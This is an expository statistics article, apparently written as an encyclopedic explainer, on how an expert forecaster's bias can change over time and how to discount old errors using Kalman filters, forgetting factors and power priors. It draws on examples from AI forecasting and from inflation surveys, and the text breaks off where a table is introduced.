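# Time-varying expert bias and the discounting of old forecasting track records

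## What a forecaster's bias is and why it may change

A forecaster's bias is the part of their error that recurs, as when an economist underestimates inflation year after year. Anyone who knows the size of the bias can correct the next forecast for it. But that size is estimated from old errors, and the bias may have changed since then because the forecaster or the world has changed. A correction that would have helped ten years ago can therefore make today's forecast worse. Statisticians deal with this by letting the estimated bias vary over time and by discounting old track records, which means giving old errors less weight than recent ones.

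This problem arises today in forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a risk analyst has an expert's forecast of how AI systems will score on a test two years from now, and a list of the expert's past errors. Some of those errors come from forecasts the expert made before late 2022, when ChatGPT brought large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) to the general public. The others are more recent. The analyst must decide how far to shift the new forecast and whether to count the older errors.

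Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Historical data are scarce, so they ask experts for the numbers. A shared bias compounds in such a model. If the experts underestimate each quantity by a factor of 1.65, the product is too low by a factor of 7.4. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an obstacle to risk models that chain probabilities together. An expert is well calibrated when events to which the expert gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

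### Bias, noise and overconfidence

A signed error is the outcome minus the forecast. If an expert forecasts a test score of 40% and the outcome is 55%, the signed error is +15 points. For AI forecasts, a positive error always means AI progressed further or sooner than the expert forecast.

If an expert's last five errors are +12, +7, +10, +4 and +12 points, their average, +9, is the natural estimate of the bias. What remains after subtracting it (+3, −2, +1, −5, +3) is noise, which follows no pattern and which nobody could have corrected in advance. The estimate of the bias is itself uncertain, by about a point and a half either way, because five errors don't average the noise out completely.

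*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between bias and noise with coins. Forecasters have to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads, which is 0.25. A forecaster who believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 0.36 and is biased, because the error is in the same direction in every round. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first of the two, and answers 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. These answers average exactly 0.25, so this forecaster has no bias, only noise. Telling bias from noise takes a record of many events, because doing so from a single event is "difficult, arguably impossible".

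Pooling experts' forecasts removes much of the noise. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and found that simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares, so using a large panel is not a substitute for correcting that bias.

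Overconfidence is a fault in an expert's stated uncertainty. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) defines it as systematically overestimating the accuracy of one's own assessment. For example, an expert might give ten ranges, each with a stated 80% probability of containing the outcome, when only five do contain it. This expert's errors may still average zero, so overconfidence doesn't require bias.

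With enough forecasts, we can distinguish a bias from distributions that are too narrow. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, look at where each outcome falls within the forecaster's probability distribution. If each of twenty distributions is divided into five equally probable slices, a calibrated forecaster should have about four outcomes in each slice. Counts of 7, 2, 2, 2 and 7 indicate that the distributions were too narrow, because too many outcomes fell in the two end slices. Counts of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 indicate a bias, because the outcomes fell mostly toward one end.

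Recalibration means adjusting a new forecast and its stated uncertainty based on past errors. For the expert with a bias of +9 points, a new forecast of 60% becomes 69%. For the expert whose 80% ranges contain the outcome half the time, the analyst makes new ranges about 1.9 times as wide, if the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. A range of 55 to 65 then becomes roughly 50 to 70.

### Choosing the scale

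Adding nine percentage points to a forecast works at 60% but not at 95%, where it gives an impossible 104%. The analyst therefore needs a scale on which the same correction makes sense for any forecast.

For quantities such as spending or computing power, that scale is logarithmic. An outcome of 200 against a forecast of 100 is a miss of 100 units, and an outcome of 2,000 against a forecast of 1,000 is a miss of 1,000. Both forecasts were too low by a factor of two, so both errors are +0.69 on the logarithmic scale. Errors in waiting times are also measured on this scale, but with the sign reversed, because a shorter wait means faster progress.

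The usual scale for probabilities and percentage scores is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is zero at 50% and approaches minus infinity at 0% and plus infinity at 100%, so no finite shift can push a forecast past either limit. Adding 0.6 on this scale moves a 40% forecast to 55%, but a 95% forecast only to 97%.

| Forecast of | Signed error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a quantity | ln(outcome) − ln(forecast) | forecast 100, outcome 200: +0.69 |
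| a waiting time | ln(forecast wait) − ln(actual wait) | forecast 8 years, event after 4: +0.69 |
| a percentage score | log-odds of outcome − log-odds of forecast | forecast 40%, outcome 55%: +0.61 |
| the probability of each of several events | log-odds of the share that happened − log-odds of forecast | 20% for each of ten AI milestones, four happened: +0.98 |

The last row needs a group of questions because a single event either happens or doesn't, and the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. A test score of exactly 100% has the same problem, so the analyst has to cap it slightly below that.

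Log-odds can also describe overconfidence, where probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) multiplies the log-odds for a group of experts by a common factor, and a factor above one means the group is overconfident. With a factor of two, experts whose information justifies 70% will answer 84%, and halving their log-odds corrects this. The paper calls the factor a bias, but in the terms used here it measures overconfidence. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) separates bias, which shifts an expert's log-odds up or down, from overconfidence, which it corrects with a calibration coefficient below one that pulls the expert's forecast back towards the baseline probability.

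### Errors that cancel

All of this is straightforward while the bias stays constant. But an expert might be too optimistic about AI in an early period and too cautious in a later one, with errors of −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Outcomes were then about 61% of the forecasts in the early period and about 165% in the later one. The average error is zero, so an analyst who recalibrates by it will leave the next forecast unchanged. If the later period continues, that forecast will again be too low by a factor of 1.65. The analyst will probably also mistake the spread of ±0.5 for noise and widen the stated uncertainty, when the forecast needed to be shifted instead.

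Four errors can't prove that anything changed. If a coin toss decided whether each error was +0.5 or −0.5, a forecaster with no bias would still produce a clean switch like this one time in eight.

Longer records contain the same pattern. Croushore (2006), in *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data*, examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of American economists. Their inflation forecasts were too low from 1971 to 1981 and slightly too high afterward. A test for bias on the early years alone rejects the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased (p = 0.012), but the same test on the whole period to 2004 does not (p = 0.87). The early result fades when Croushore measures outcomes with inflation figures from before the government's major revisions. But Rossi and Sekhposyan, in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*,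 built tests that allow for unstable conditions, applied them to Federal Reserve and survey forecasts, and found more evidence of systematic error than earlier tests had.

Wu and Griffin point out that if an analyst recalibrates forecasts with a single correction estimated from the whole record, that correction fits the forecaster's average bias over the record. It is therefore wrong in every period when the bias differs from that average.

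### Why a bias changes

A bias can change gradually (drift) or suddenly (a break). Errors that climb from +0.1 to +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4 suggest drift, while errors that stay near zero, then jump to +0.5 and remain there suggest a break. Either can have several causes, and the two call for different responses from the analyst.

An expert's bias may change because the expert learns. Someone who sees a run of errors around +0.5 can remove the bias by raising later forecasts by 0.5. An analyst who keeps applying the old correction then corrects twice, and turns a good forecast into one with an error of −0.5. Satopää and colleagues assume in their model that forecasters want good scores and so remove any bias they know about, which leaves only the bias they are unaware of. If that is right, telling experts about their bias may be enough to make the earlier estimate of it obsolete.

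A panel's average bias may change because its membership changes, even if each person's bias stays the same. Suppose half of a panel has a bias of +0.2 and the other half +0.8, for an average of +0.5. If the more biased group makes up three quarters of the next panel, the average rises to +0.65. In the fisheries study behind Perälä and colleagues' model, experienced experts were better calibrated than inexperienced ones, which is a reason to expect such differences within a profession.

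A forecaster's bias may also change because the questions change. The fisheries experts estimated the size of each fish stock as a share of what it would be without fishing, for stocks whose true state the researchers knew. Their estimates were too high for depleted stocks and too low for healthy ones. Their average error would therefore be negative on a batch of depleted stocks and positive on a batch of healthy ones, even if the experts themselves had not changed. An AI expert who used to forecast next year's test scores and now forecasts the economy in 2040 may likewise have a quite different bias on the new questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

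Finally, the world may speed up while the expert's method stays the same. If an expert assumes that some measure of AI capability doubles every year, the expert's errors average zero while that is true. If the measure starts doubling every six months, the error, in natural logs, becomes +0.69 for a forecast one year ahead and +1.39 for a forecast two years ahead. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) describes the same mechanism in economic models with fixed parameters. The parameters are in effect an average over the different conditions in the data, so when conditions differ from that average, the model errs in one direction for as long as those conditions last.

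A change of bias is therefore poor evidence that an expert has become careless. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, an essay on a working paper by Roman Frydman and his co-author Tabor, describes several breaks in the average error of American inflation forecasters between 1970 and 2021, including some changes of sign. Frydman and Tabor argue that perfectly rational forecasters would err in this way if the economy changed in ways that nobody could foresee. The data support the existence of the breaks, but the claim about rationality is a theoretical interpretation. Whether that claim is true matters little to an analyst who only wants to correct the next forecast.

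### Old forecasts and old errors

Discounting an old forecast because its information is out of date is different from discounting an old track record because the forecaster's bias may have changed. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. An analyst who wants to know what researchers expect should use the newer figure even if the researchers' bias has not changed.

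An old error is a different kind of evidence because it records how a past forecast turned out, which later news can't change. It loses value only if the forecaster's bias has changed since. The two surveys haven't produced any errors yet because the event they asked about hasn't happened. An error's age can be counted from the date the forecast was made or the date it came due. A ten-year forecast made in 2016 produces a new error in 2026, but that error measures the expert's judgment in 2016.

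How much weight old errors should get depends on whether the bias has changed. Suppose the noise in a single error has a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. If the bias is constant, averaging sixteen errors estimates it with a standard error of about 0.15. Using only the latest two raises the standard error to about 0.42, nearly three times as much. But if the bias was −0.5 during the first fourteen errors and is now +0.5, the average of all sixteen will be off by almost 0.9, and adding more errors from the old period would make it worse.

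Old errors may mislead, but discarding them leaves few data. Croushore corrected professional inflation forecasts from 1978 onwards for the bias in their past errors, using only the data available at each date, and the typical error rose from 1.09 to 1.66 percentage points. It was 1.76 when he used only the last ten years of forecasts and 1.69 when he used the last five, so dropping the old errors did not help. In the journal version of the paper, Croushore (2010) adds that the episodes of persistent error were so short that they had nearly disappeared by the time anyone could identify them. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, Eva and Winkler (2023) similarly find, across a wider set of economic surveys, that many of the biases researchers had reported were unstable and that correcting for them could not have improved later forecasts. There were exceptions,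 notably the average bias in interest-rate forecasts.

A method can compromise between keeping every error and discarding the old ones. *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis with Outcome-Dependent Pools* (2018), for instance, gives each forecaster a bias that can change slightly from one period to the next, and gradually gives older evidence less weight. Any such method is hard to apply to AI experts. As Sarma and colleagues point out, forecasters have only begun to build track records that outsiders can check, and no forecasts of the arrival of human-level AI have resolved.

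## A Bayesian model of a bias that drifts

An analyst can treat an expert's forecast as data, like a reading from an instrument that may be off by a constant amount. Peter Morris set out this approach in papers of 1974 and 1977, and Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown adopted it in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1979). The analyst estimates how probable the forecast would be under each possible outcome, then uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each outcome given the forecast.

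### When the bias is constant

Suppose each signed error is a constant bias b plus noise, and the noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance r. Before seeing any errors, the analyst has a rough idea of the bias, also in the form of a bell curve, with mean m₀ and variance P₀. After n errors with average ē, the estimated bias m and its variance P are:

1/P = 1/P₀ + n/r

m = P × (m₀/P₀ + nē/r)

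The estimate is a weighted average of the analyst's first idea and the average error, and the errors get more weight as they accumulate.

The five errors of the expert in the earlier example average +9 points, and the variance of the noise is about 12. If the analyst started out thinking that the bias was probably within 6 points of zero (m₀ = 0, P₀ = 36), the estimate is now +8.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A new forecast of 60% is corrected to 68.4%. The variance of the corrected forecast is r + P, or 14.25, which includes both the noise and the uncertainty about the bias. If the analyst also had an independent forecast of 50%, give or take 10 points, the same weighting would give the expert 88% of the weight and produce a combined forecast of 66%.

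This calculation gives every forecast from the expert the same weight, however extreme. Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, describe an alternative in which the analyst mixes the expert's forecast with a fallback distribution and gives the expert less weight when the forecast is far from what the analyst expected. With the settings in one of their examples, the expert's weight is about 30% for a forecast one standard deviation from expectations and 8% at two standard deviations. This protects against blunders, but it also gives less weight to an expert who is the first to notice that conditions have changed.

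### Letting the bias drift

A state-space model drops the assumption that the bias is constant. It needs two equations:

error = bias + noise (variance r)

new bias = old bias + drift (variance q)

The bias follows a random walk. Its drift is random with mean zero, so the bias is as likely to rise as to fall and has no normal level to return to. If q is zero, the bias never moves and the model is the fixed-bias model.

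The analyst can track such a bias with the Kalman filter, a procedure that engineers also use to follow moving objects from noisy measurements. At any time the analyst has an estimate m of the bias and a variance P for that estimate. Each new error e then requires four steps:

1. Add q to P, because the bias may have drifted since the last error. The estimate m stays where it is, because the drift could have gone either way.
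2. Calculate the surprise, e − m.
3. Calculate the gain, K = P/(P + r).
4. Add K times the surprise to m, and multiply P by (1 − K).

The gain K is the value that minimizes the variance of the new estimate. Moving the estimate by a fraction K of the surprise shrinks the old error to (1 − K) times its size but adds K times the noise. The variance of the new estimate is therefore (1 − K)²P + K²r, which is smallest when K = P/(P + r) and then equals (1 − K)P. The gain rises with the analyst's uncertainty about the bias and falls with the noise in the data.

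### Six errors by hand

Suppose the noise in an expert's errors has a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. Measuring errors in units of 0.6 gives r = 1. Let q = 0.1, so that over ten errors the bias typically drifts by about as much as the noise in a single error. The analyst starts with a bias estimate of zero and a variance of 1, which already allows for any drift before the first error. The expert's first three errors are negative and the next three are positive.

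| Error | Surprise | Gain | Estimate if the bias drifts | Estimate if the bias is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| −0.4 | +0.10 | 0.38 | −0.46 | −0.47 |
| −1.2 | −0.74 | 0.32 | −0.70 | −0.65 |
| +0.7 | +1.40 | 0.30 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
| +1.3 | +1.58 | 0.28 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| +1.0 | +0.83 | 0.28 | +0.40 | +0.06 |

In the second row, P is 0.5 after the first error, and adding q makes it 0.6. The gain is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. The surprise is −0.4 − (−0.5) = +0.1, so the estimate rises by 0.0375, from −0.50 to −0.46. The new P is 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375, which is used for the third error.

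By the end, the two estimates lead to different corrections. The filter's estimate of +0.40 units is 0.24 on the logarithmic scale, so the analyst multiplies the next forecast by 1.27. An analyst who assumes a fixed bias multiplies it by only 1.03. Both corrections may be too small, since the last three errors average +1.0, which corresponds to a factor of 1.82. The filter is not always more accurate than the fixed-bias model. When the fourth error arrived, the filter's estimate was slightly further off because it had followed the early errors more closely.

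The filter also gives the uncertainty of the next forecast. The total variance is 1.38, the sum of 0.28 for the estimated bias, 0.1 for further drift and 1 for noise. A forecast of 100 becomes 127 after correction for bias, with an 80% range of roughly 50 to 310. Most of that width comes from noise, which correcting for bias cannot remove.

### The long-run gain

In the table the gain falls quickly at first and then levels off. It levels off because each error reduces the uncertainty about the bias, while the drift before the next error puts some back. Eventually the two balance. If P is the variance just before an error arrives, the error reduces it to Pr/(P + r) and the drift adds q, so at the balance point

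P = Pr/(P + r) + q

Multiplying out gives P² − qP − qr = 0, and therefore

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2, with K = P/(P + r).

For r = 1 and q = 0.1, P is 0.37 and K is 0.27. The gain depends only on the ratio of q to r. It is about 0.10 when q is a hundredth of r and 0.62 when they are equal. If the bias is fixed, the gain keeps shrinking toward zero, and in this example the hundredth error would move the estimate by only 1% of the surprise.

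A constant gain of 0.27 gives the latest error a weight of 0.27, the one before it 0.20 and the one before that 0.14. Each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.73, which is the model's forgetting factor.

### Bias that depends on the forecast

An expert may be about right on average forecasts and much too low on high ones. The analyst can allow for this by modelling the error as a + c × level + noise, where the level is the forecast minus the expert's average forecast. Both a and c can drift, and the filter divides each surprise between them according to how uncertain each one is. If their variances are 0.4 and 0.1, the noise variance is 1, and the forecast is two units above average, a surprise of +0.9 raises a by 0.2 and c by 0.1. The analyst's correction then rises by 0.4 for forecasts at that level, by 0.2 for average ones, and not at all for forecasts two units below average.

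Perälä and colleagues instead make the bias depend on the true value, using a smooth curve that doesn't change over time. To use the curve, an analyst who has only the forecast must consider how likely the expert would have been to give it under each possible true value. Sorting past errors by outcome is an unsafe shortcut. Outcomes that noise pushes up are both higher than average and above their forecasts, so even an unbiased forecaster will seem to underestimate high outcomes.

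### Changing overconfidence

An expert's overconfidence can also drift. The analyst can model this by setting the noise variance to the expert's stated variance multiplied by a factor that can change over time. A factor of four means that the expert's ranges should be twice as wide. Perälä and colleagues use a similar factor but keep it constant. Their prior gives a 60% chance that the expert's stated precision should be multiplied by between a half and two, and they then update this prior with data.

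The size of each surprise is evidence about the noise. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting* (McAlinn and West, 2017) multiplies the estimated noise variance by (n + z²)/(n + 1) after every outcome, where z is the surprise in standard deviations and n is the number of errors the old estimate counts for after discounting. If n is 9.5, a surprise of two standard deviations raises the variance by 29%, and a surprise of zero lowers it by 10%.

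A single large surprise could mean that the expert's bias has moved or that their forecasts have become noisier. Several surprises with the same sign suggest that the bias has moved, while large surprises in both directions suggest more noise. Two or three recent errors are often too few to tell which has happened.

### Irregular gaps

Questions rarely resolve at even intervals, so the analyst adds to P the drift variance per year, q, times the number of years since the last error. After the six errors above, P was 0.28. If the next error comes one step later, the gain is about 0.27, but if it comes ten steps later, P has grown to 1.28 and the gain is 0.56. The new error counts for more after a longer gap because the old estimate has become less reliable. When several questions come from the same date, the analyst processes them in sequence without adding drift between them.

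This assumes their noise is independent. If one unexpected breakthrough decides ten questions about AI, the ten errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

An error reflects the expert's bias on the day of the forecast, so it belongs at that date in the record. When a long-range forecast resolves, the analyst must insert its error at the forecast date and rerun the filter from there.

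### Several experts

Experts in the same field read the same papers and results, so their biases may move together. A hierarchical model splits each expert's bias into a part shared by the whole panel and an individual part, and lets both drift, so one expert's error can improve the correction for another.

Suppose the shared part has a variance of 0.3, each individual part has a variance of 0.1, and the noise variance is 1. Anna's error is 1.4 higher than the analyst expected. Her estimated bias rises by 0.4, since the gain is 0.4/1.4. Ben has no resolved questions this year, but his estimated bias rises by 0.3, because the part he shares with Anna accounts for three quarters of the variance in her bias. If five experts all had errors 1.4 higher than expected, the estimate of the shared part would rise by 0.81. That figure holds only if the noise is independent across experts. Experts who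 miss the same event share its noise too, and the analyst would mistake one piece of bad luck for a change in everyone's bias.

Perälä and colleagues similarly divide their six fisheries experts into three groups by education and experience. Each group has its own average bias curve, and its members vary around that curve. Satopää and colleagues also have a hierarchical model for tournament forecasters. The fisheries model doesn't include drift, so adding drift to shared bias means combining two models that have mostly been separate.

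### Combining many forecasters

McAlinn and West's method, dynamic Bayesian predictive synthesis, is the full version of the drifting-bias model for many forecasters. At each time t, the outcome y depends on the forecasts x₁ to x_J:

yₜ = θ₀ₜ + θ₁ₜx₁ₜ + … + θ_Jₜx_Jₜ + noise

The intercept θ₀ and the coefficients θ₁ to θ_J all follow random walks. If there is only one forecaster and the coefficient stays at 1, the intercept is the forecaster's bias and the model is the one in the table of six errors. A coefficient below 1 means that the forecasts vary too much and the analyst should shrink them. The bias then depends on the forecast as well as the intercept. With an intercept of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.8, a forecast of 2.5 needs no correction, a forecast of 1 is too low and a forecast of 5 is too high.

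When there are several forecasters, the coefficients also reflect how much their information overlaps. Two who always agree shouldn't get twice the weight of one, and a coefficient can be negative. Unlike many ways of averaging forecasts, McAlinn and West's model doesn't force the coefficients to add up to one. If two forecasters predict inflation of 3% and 4% and the outcome is 2%, no average of the two forecasts can equal the outcome, but an intercept of −1.5 with two coefficients of a half gives exactly 2%.

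Forecasters in this method supply whole probability distributions, so each x is an unknown value drawn from one forecaster's distribution. A forecaster who gives a wide distribution therefore adds more uncertainty to the result. Because x is unknown, the analyst can't run the Kalman filter just once. McAlinn and West alternate many thousands of times between drawing plausible values of x and estimating the coefficients for those values, and they repeat the whole process every quarter. Masuda and Irie (2023), in *Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, found a shortcut that cut the computation for a late quarter from about six minutes to half a second.

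*Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (McAlinn, Aastveit and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to several quantities at once. Each quantity has its own drifting intercept and coefficients, because a forecaster may forecast inflation well but interest rates badly. The noise can be correlated across quantities.

### The inflation test

McAlinn and West tested their method on quarterly US inflation. The four forecasters were simple statistical models that predicted inflation from its own past values and, in two cases, also from unemployment and interest rates. They trained the method on data from 1977 to 1989, then compared its forecasts with the outcomes over the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014, updating it each quarter. The table gives the mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

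| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic synthesis, fitted to each horizon | 0.0512 | 0.3686 |
| Dynamic synthesis, fitted one quarter ahead only | 0.0512 | 0.4001 |
| Changing weights that add up to one | 0.0571 | 0.4156 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.0575 | 0.4275 |
| Best single model | 0.0598 | 0.4156 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.0617 | 0.4882 |

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given its record. By 1990 it had put nearly all its weight on one model, which turned out not to be the best.

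The improvement is modest. One quarter ahead, the typical error was 0.240 points for the equal-weight average and 0.226 for dynamic synthesis, a reduction of about 6%. Four quarters ahead, the reduction was about 7% if the analyst fitted the method to forecasts made four quarters in advance. McAlinn and West also tried extrapolating from the one-quarter version. Its point forecasts were still better than the equal-weight average, but its distributions were much too narrow, and in a typical quarter the equal-weight average gave the actual outcome more than twice as much probability density. An analyst who applies a correction learned on short-range forecasts to longer ones can therefore be badly overconfident.

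It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from tracking a changing bias. The intercept moved further from zero at the longer horizon and rose in the years up to and during the 2008 financial crisis, which suggests that it helped. But McAlinn and West didn't test the intercept, the drift and the overlap between models separately. They also chose their forgetting factors partly for their forecast accuracy, although they report that nearby values led to the same conclusions. And they used inflation figures as revised up to early 2015, which nobody had at the time. Croushore's corrections, which didn't use later revisions, made human forecasts worse. The two results are compatible, because four models with fixed formulas may have more persistent errors than professionals who can learn from theirs.

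Takanashi and McAlinn (2019), in *Predictions with dynamic Bayesian predictive synthesis are exact minimax*, offer a theoretical reason for the method's success. They prove that the method has the smallest possible worst-case expected loss, measured against the best possible combination of the same forecasts, if the analyst starts with no opinion about the coefficients. This is reassuring when every forecaster is wrong in some way, but it doesn't imply better results in ordinary cases and can't make up for forecasts that contain little information.

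Masuda and Irie repeated the inflation test with data up to the end of 2022, and the method performed poorly when inflation surged after the pandemic. All four models were slow to react. The intercept and coefficients were slow too, because they follow a random walk with small steps, which makes a sudden large change, such as a jump in bias, very improbable. Masuda and Irie got better results by lowering the forgetting factors when recent forecasts had been poor.

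### Why a short record can't settle the rate of drift

In the example with six errors, the analyst assumed that q was 0.1. In practice q is unknown, and six errors contain very little information about it. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of q. The second column shows how probable the six errors are under each value, relative to their probability if the bias never changes.

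| Drift variance q | Relative probability of the six errors | Estimated bias | Multiply next forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.06 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | +0.40 | 1.27 |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | +0.63 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | +0.81 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.98 | +0.94 | 1.75 |

The errors are only weak evidence that the bias has moved, even though they change sign halfway through. They are almost as probable with no drift as with a drift as large as the noise, and drifts in between make them at most about 1.5 times more probable. Yet across these drifts the corrections range from 3% to 75%. This example also assumes that the analyst knows how large the noise is, which makes the problem easier.

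Six errors are so little evidence that the analyst's prior on q largely determines the answer. An analyst who thought all five values equally likely beforehand would get an average estimated bias of +0.58 and raise the next forecast by 41%. One who was 80% sure that the bias was constant, and divided the other 20% evenly among the remaining four values, would raise it by only 13%.

A longer record makes it easier to tell whether a forecaster's bias drifts. The difference between two errors made k steps apart by the same forecaster has variance 2r + kq. With r = 1, the variance for errors ten steps apart is 2 if the bias is constant and 3 if q is 0.1. Telling these two apart with reasonable confidence takes about thirty independent pairs of errors. A quarterly economic survey can supply that many pairs after some decades, but six resolved questions from an AI expert are too few.

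McAlinn and West advise testing different rates of adaptation on an early stretch of data and choosing a slower rate if the model's coefficients look jumpy. That is sensible when there are fifty quarters to test on, but an analyst of AI forecasts has to get the prior on q from elsewhere. The analyst can either assume that many experts share one rate of drift and pool their errors, or borrow the rate from a field with longer records. Borrowing a rate also requires assuming that biases in AI forecasts change about as fast as biases in, say, inflation forecasts. If they change faster, the analyst will choose too small a gain and correct for a bias that the experts no longer have.

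## Forgetting factors and how fast to discount old errors

An analyst who can't estimate the rate of drift can instead choose how quickly old errors lose weight. With a forgetting factor δ, an error i steps old has a weight of δⁱ, so the latest error has a weight of 1 and the one before it δ. The estimated bias is the weighted average of the errors. Over a long record the weights add up to 1/(1 − δ), which is the effective memory. If δ is 0.8, a record of a hundred errors counts as only five.

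The last two columns of the table apply each factor to the six errors from the earlier example (−1.0, −0.4, −1.2, +0.7, +1.3 and +1.0, in units of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale), this time without a prior.

| Forgetting factor | Weight after 5 steps | Weight after 10 steps | Effective memory | Estimated bias | Multiply next forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | whole record | +0.07 | 1.04 |
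| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 20 | +0.14 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 5 | +0.37 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 2 | +0.82 | 1.64 |

A forgetting factor can apply per error or per year. If an expert has four resolved questions a year, a factor of 0.8 per error amounts to 0.41 per year. Biases presumably drift with time rather than with the number of questions, so a yearly factor usually makes more sense. With a yearly factor of 0.8, the effective memory for the same expert is five years, or twenty errors.

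### What a forgetting factor assumes about drift

Before each new error, the Kalman filter adds a drift variance q to P, the variance of the estimated bias. With a forgetting factor, the analyst divides P by δ instead. This is the same as setting

q = (1/δ − 1) × P

so the assumed drift is proportional to the current uncertainty. A factor of 0.8 raises the variance by 25% at every step. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, use this shortcut because specifying the drift in full takes information that forecasters rarely have.

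The long-run gain follows in a few lines. The precision of the estimate is 1/P. Forgetting multiplies it by δ, and a new error with noise variance r adds 1/r. When the two balance,

1/P = δ/P + 1/r, so P = (1 − δ)r

The variance after an update always equals the gain times r, so the gain is 1 − δ. With δ = 0.8, the analyst moves the estimated bias by a fifth of each surprise.

The analyst can also calculate the long-run drift that a forgetting factor implies, using q = r(1 − δ)²/δ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, the bias typically moves by 0.03 per step for a forgetting factor of 0.95, by 0.13 for 0.8 and by 0.42 for 0.5. Someone who picks a yearly forgetting factor of 0.5 is therefore making the strong assumption that an expert's bias commonly changes by a factor of about 1.5 within a year, though this may be right for AI forecasts.

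### Moving windows and power priors

A moving window gives the last few errors equal weight and ignores the rest. Raftery and colleagues note that a forgetting factor of δ is roughly comparable to a window of 1/(1 − δ) errors. Windows are easy to explain, but the estimate can jump just because an old error drops out. A window of five puts the bias in the example at +0.28. If the next error is exactly +0.28, the window drops the old error of −0.4 and the estimate rises to +0.42. If the error after that also matches the estimate, the window drops the −1.2 and the estimate rises to +0.74. With exponential weights, an error that matches the estimate leaves it unchanged.

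Sometimes the analyst has a batch of old errors that all deserve the same discount, such as those from before ChatGPT. The power prior suits this case. As *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* recounts, Ibrahim and Chen proposed it for medical trials, where statisticians want to use earlier patients' results without giving them full weight. They raise the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

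prior for the bias ∝ (likelihood of the old errors)^a₀ × initial prior

Old data can be discounted by raising their likelihood to a power a₀, where 0 discards them and 1 pools them fully with the new data. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains that, for values in between, n₀ old observations can be interpreted as a₀ × n₀ observations. Exponential forgetting increases the discount with age by raising the likelihood of an error i steps old to the power δⁱ.

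Suppose an expert's ten old errors average −0.5 on the log scale and three recent ones average +0.7. With a power of 1, the old errors get full weight, the estimated bias is −0.22, and the analyst cuts the next forecast by 20%. With a power of 0.2, the ten errors count as two, the estimate is +0.22, and the analyst raises the forecast by 25%. With a power of 0, the forecast doubles. The choice of power therefore determines whether the analyst raises or cuts the forecast, and *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* reports that the difficulty of choosing it is the main criticism of the method. Statisticians either try several powers and compare the results, or put a prior on the power.

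The method also works for yes-or-no records, and *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the formula. Suppose an expert gave 20 ranges in the past, each with 80% confidence, and 8 contained the outcome. With a power of 0.25, this old record counts as 2 hits and 3 misses. Starting from a uniform prior, the analyst gives the next range a 43% chance of containing the outcome, against 41% if the old record had full weight. After five new hits in a row, the discounted estimate rises to 67% and the undiscounted one only to 52%.

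### When no question resolves for years

Dividing P by δ at every step makes the uncertainty grow exponentially if no errors arrive to reduce it. When a question finally resolves, the gain is close to 1, and the analyst mistakes a single noisy error for the bias. Engineers call this problem blow-up, and Hill and Rodrigues (2022), in *Forgetting Approaches to Improve Forecasting*, describe it as discarding information faster than new data replace it.

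One remedy is to forget towards a baseline prior, which is what the analyst would believe about the bias without a track record. After k steps without observing an error, the analyst gives the old estimate's precision a weight of δᵏ and the baseline's precision a weight of 1 − δᵏ. The table starts from an estimated bias of +0.6 with a variance of 0.2, and uses a forgetting factor δ of 0.8, a noise variance of 1, and a baseline of 0 with a variance of 1.

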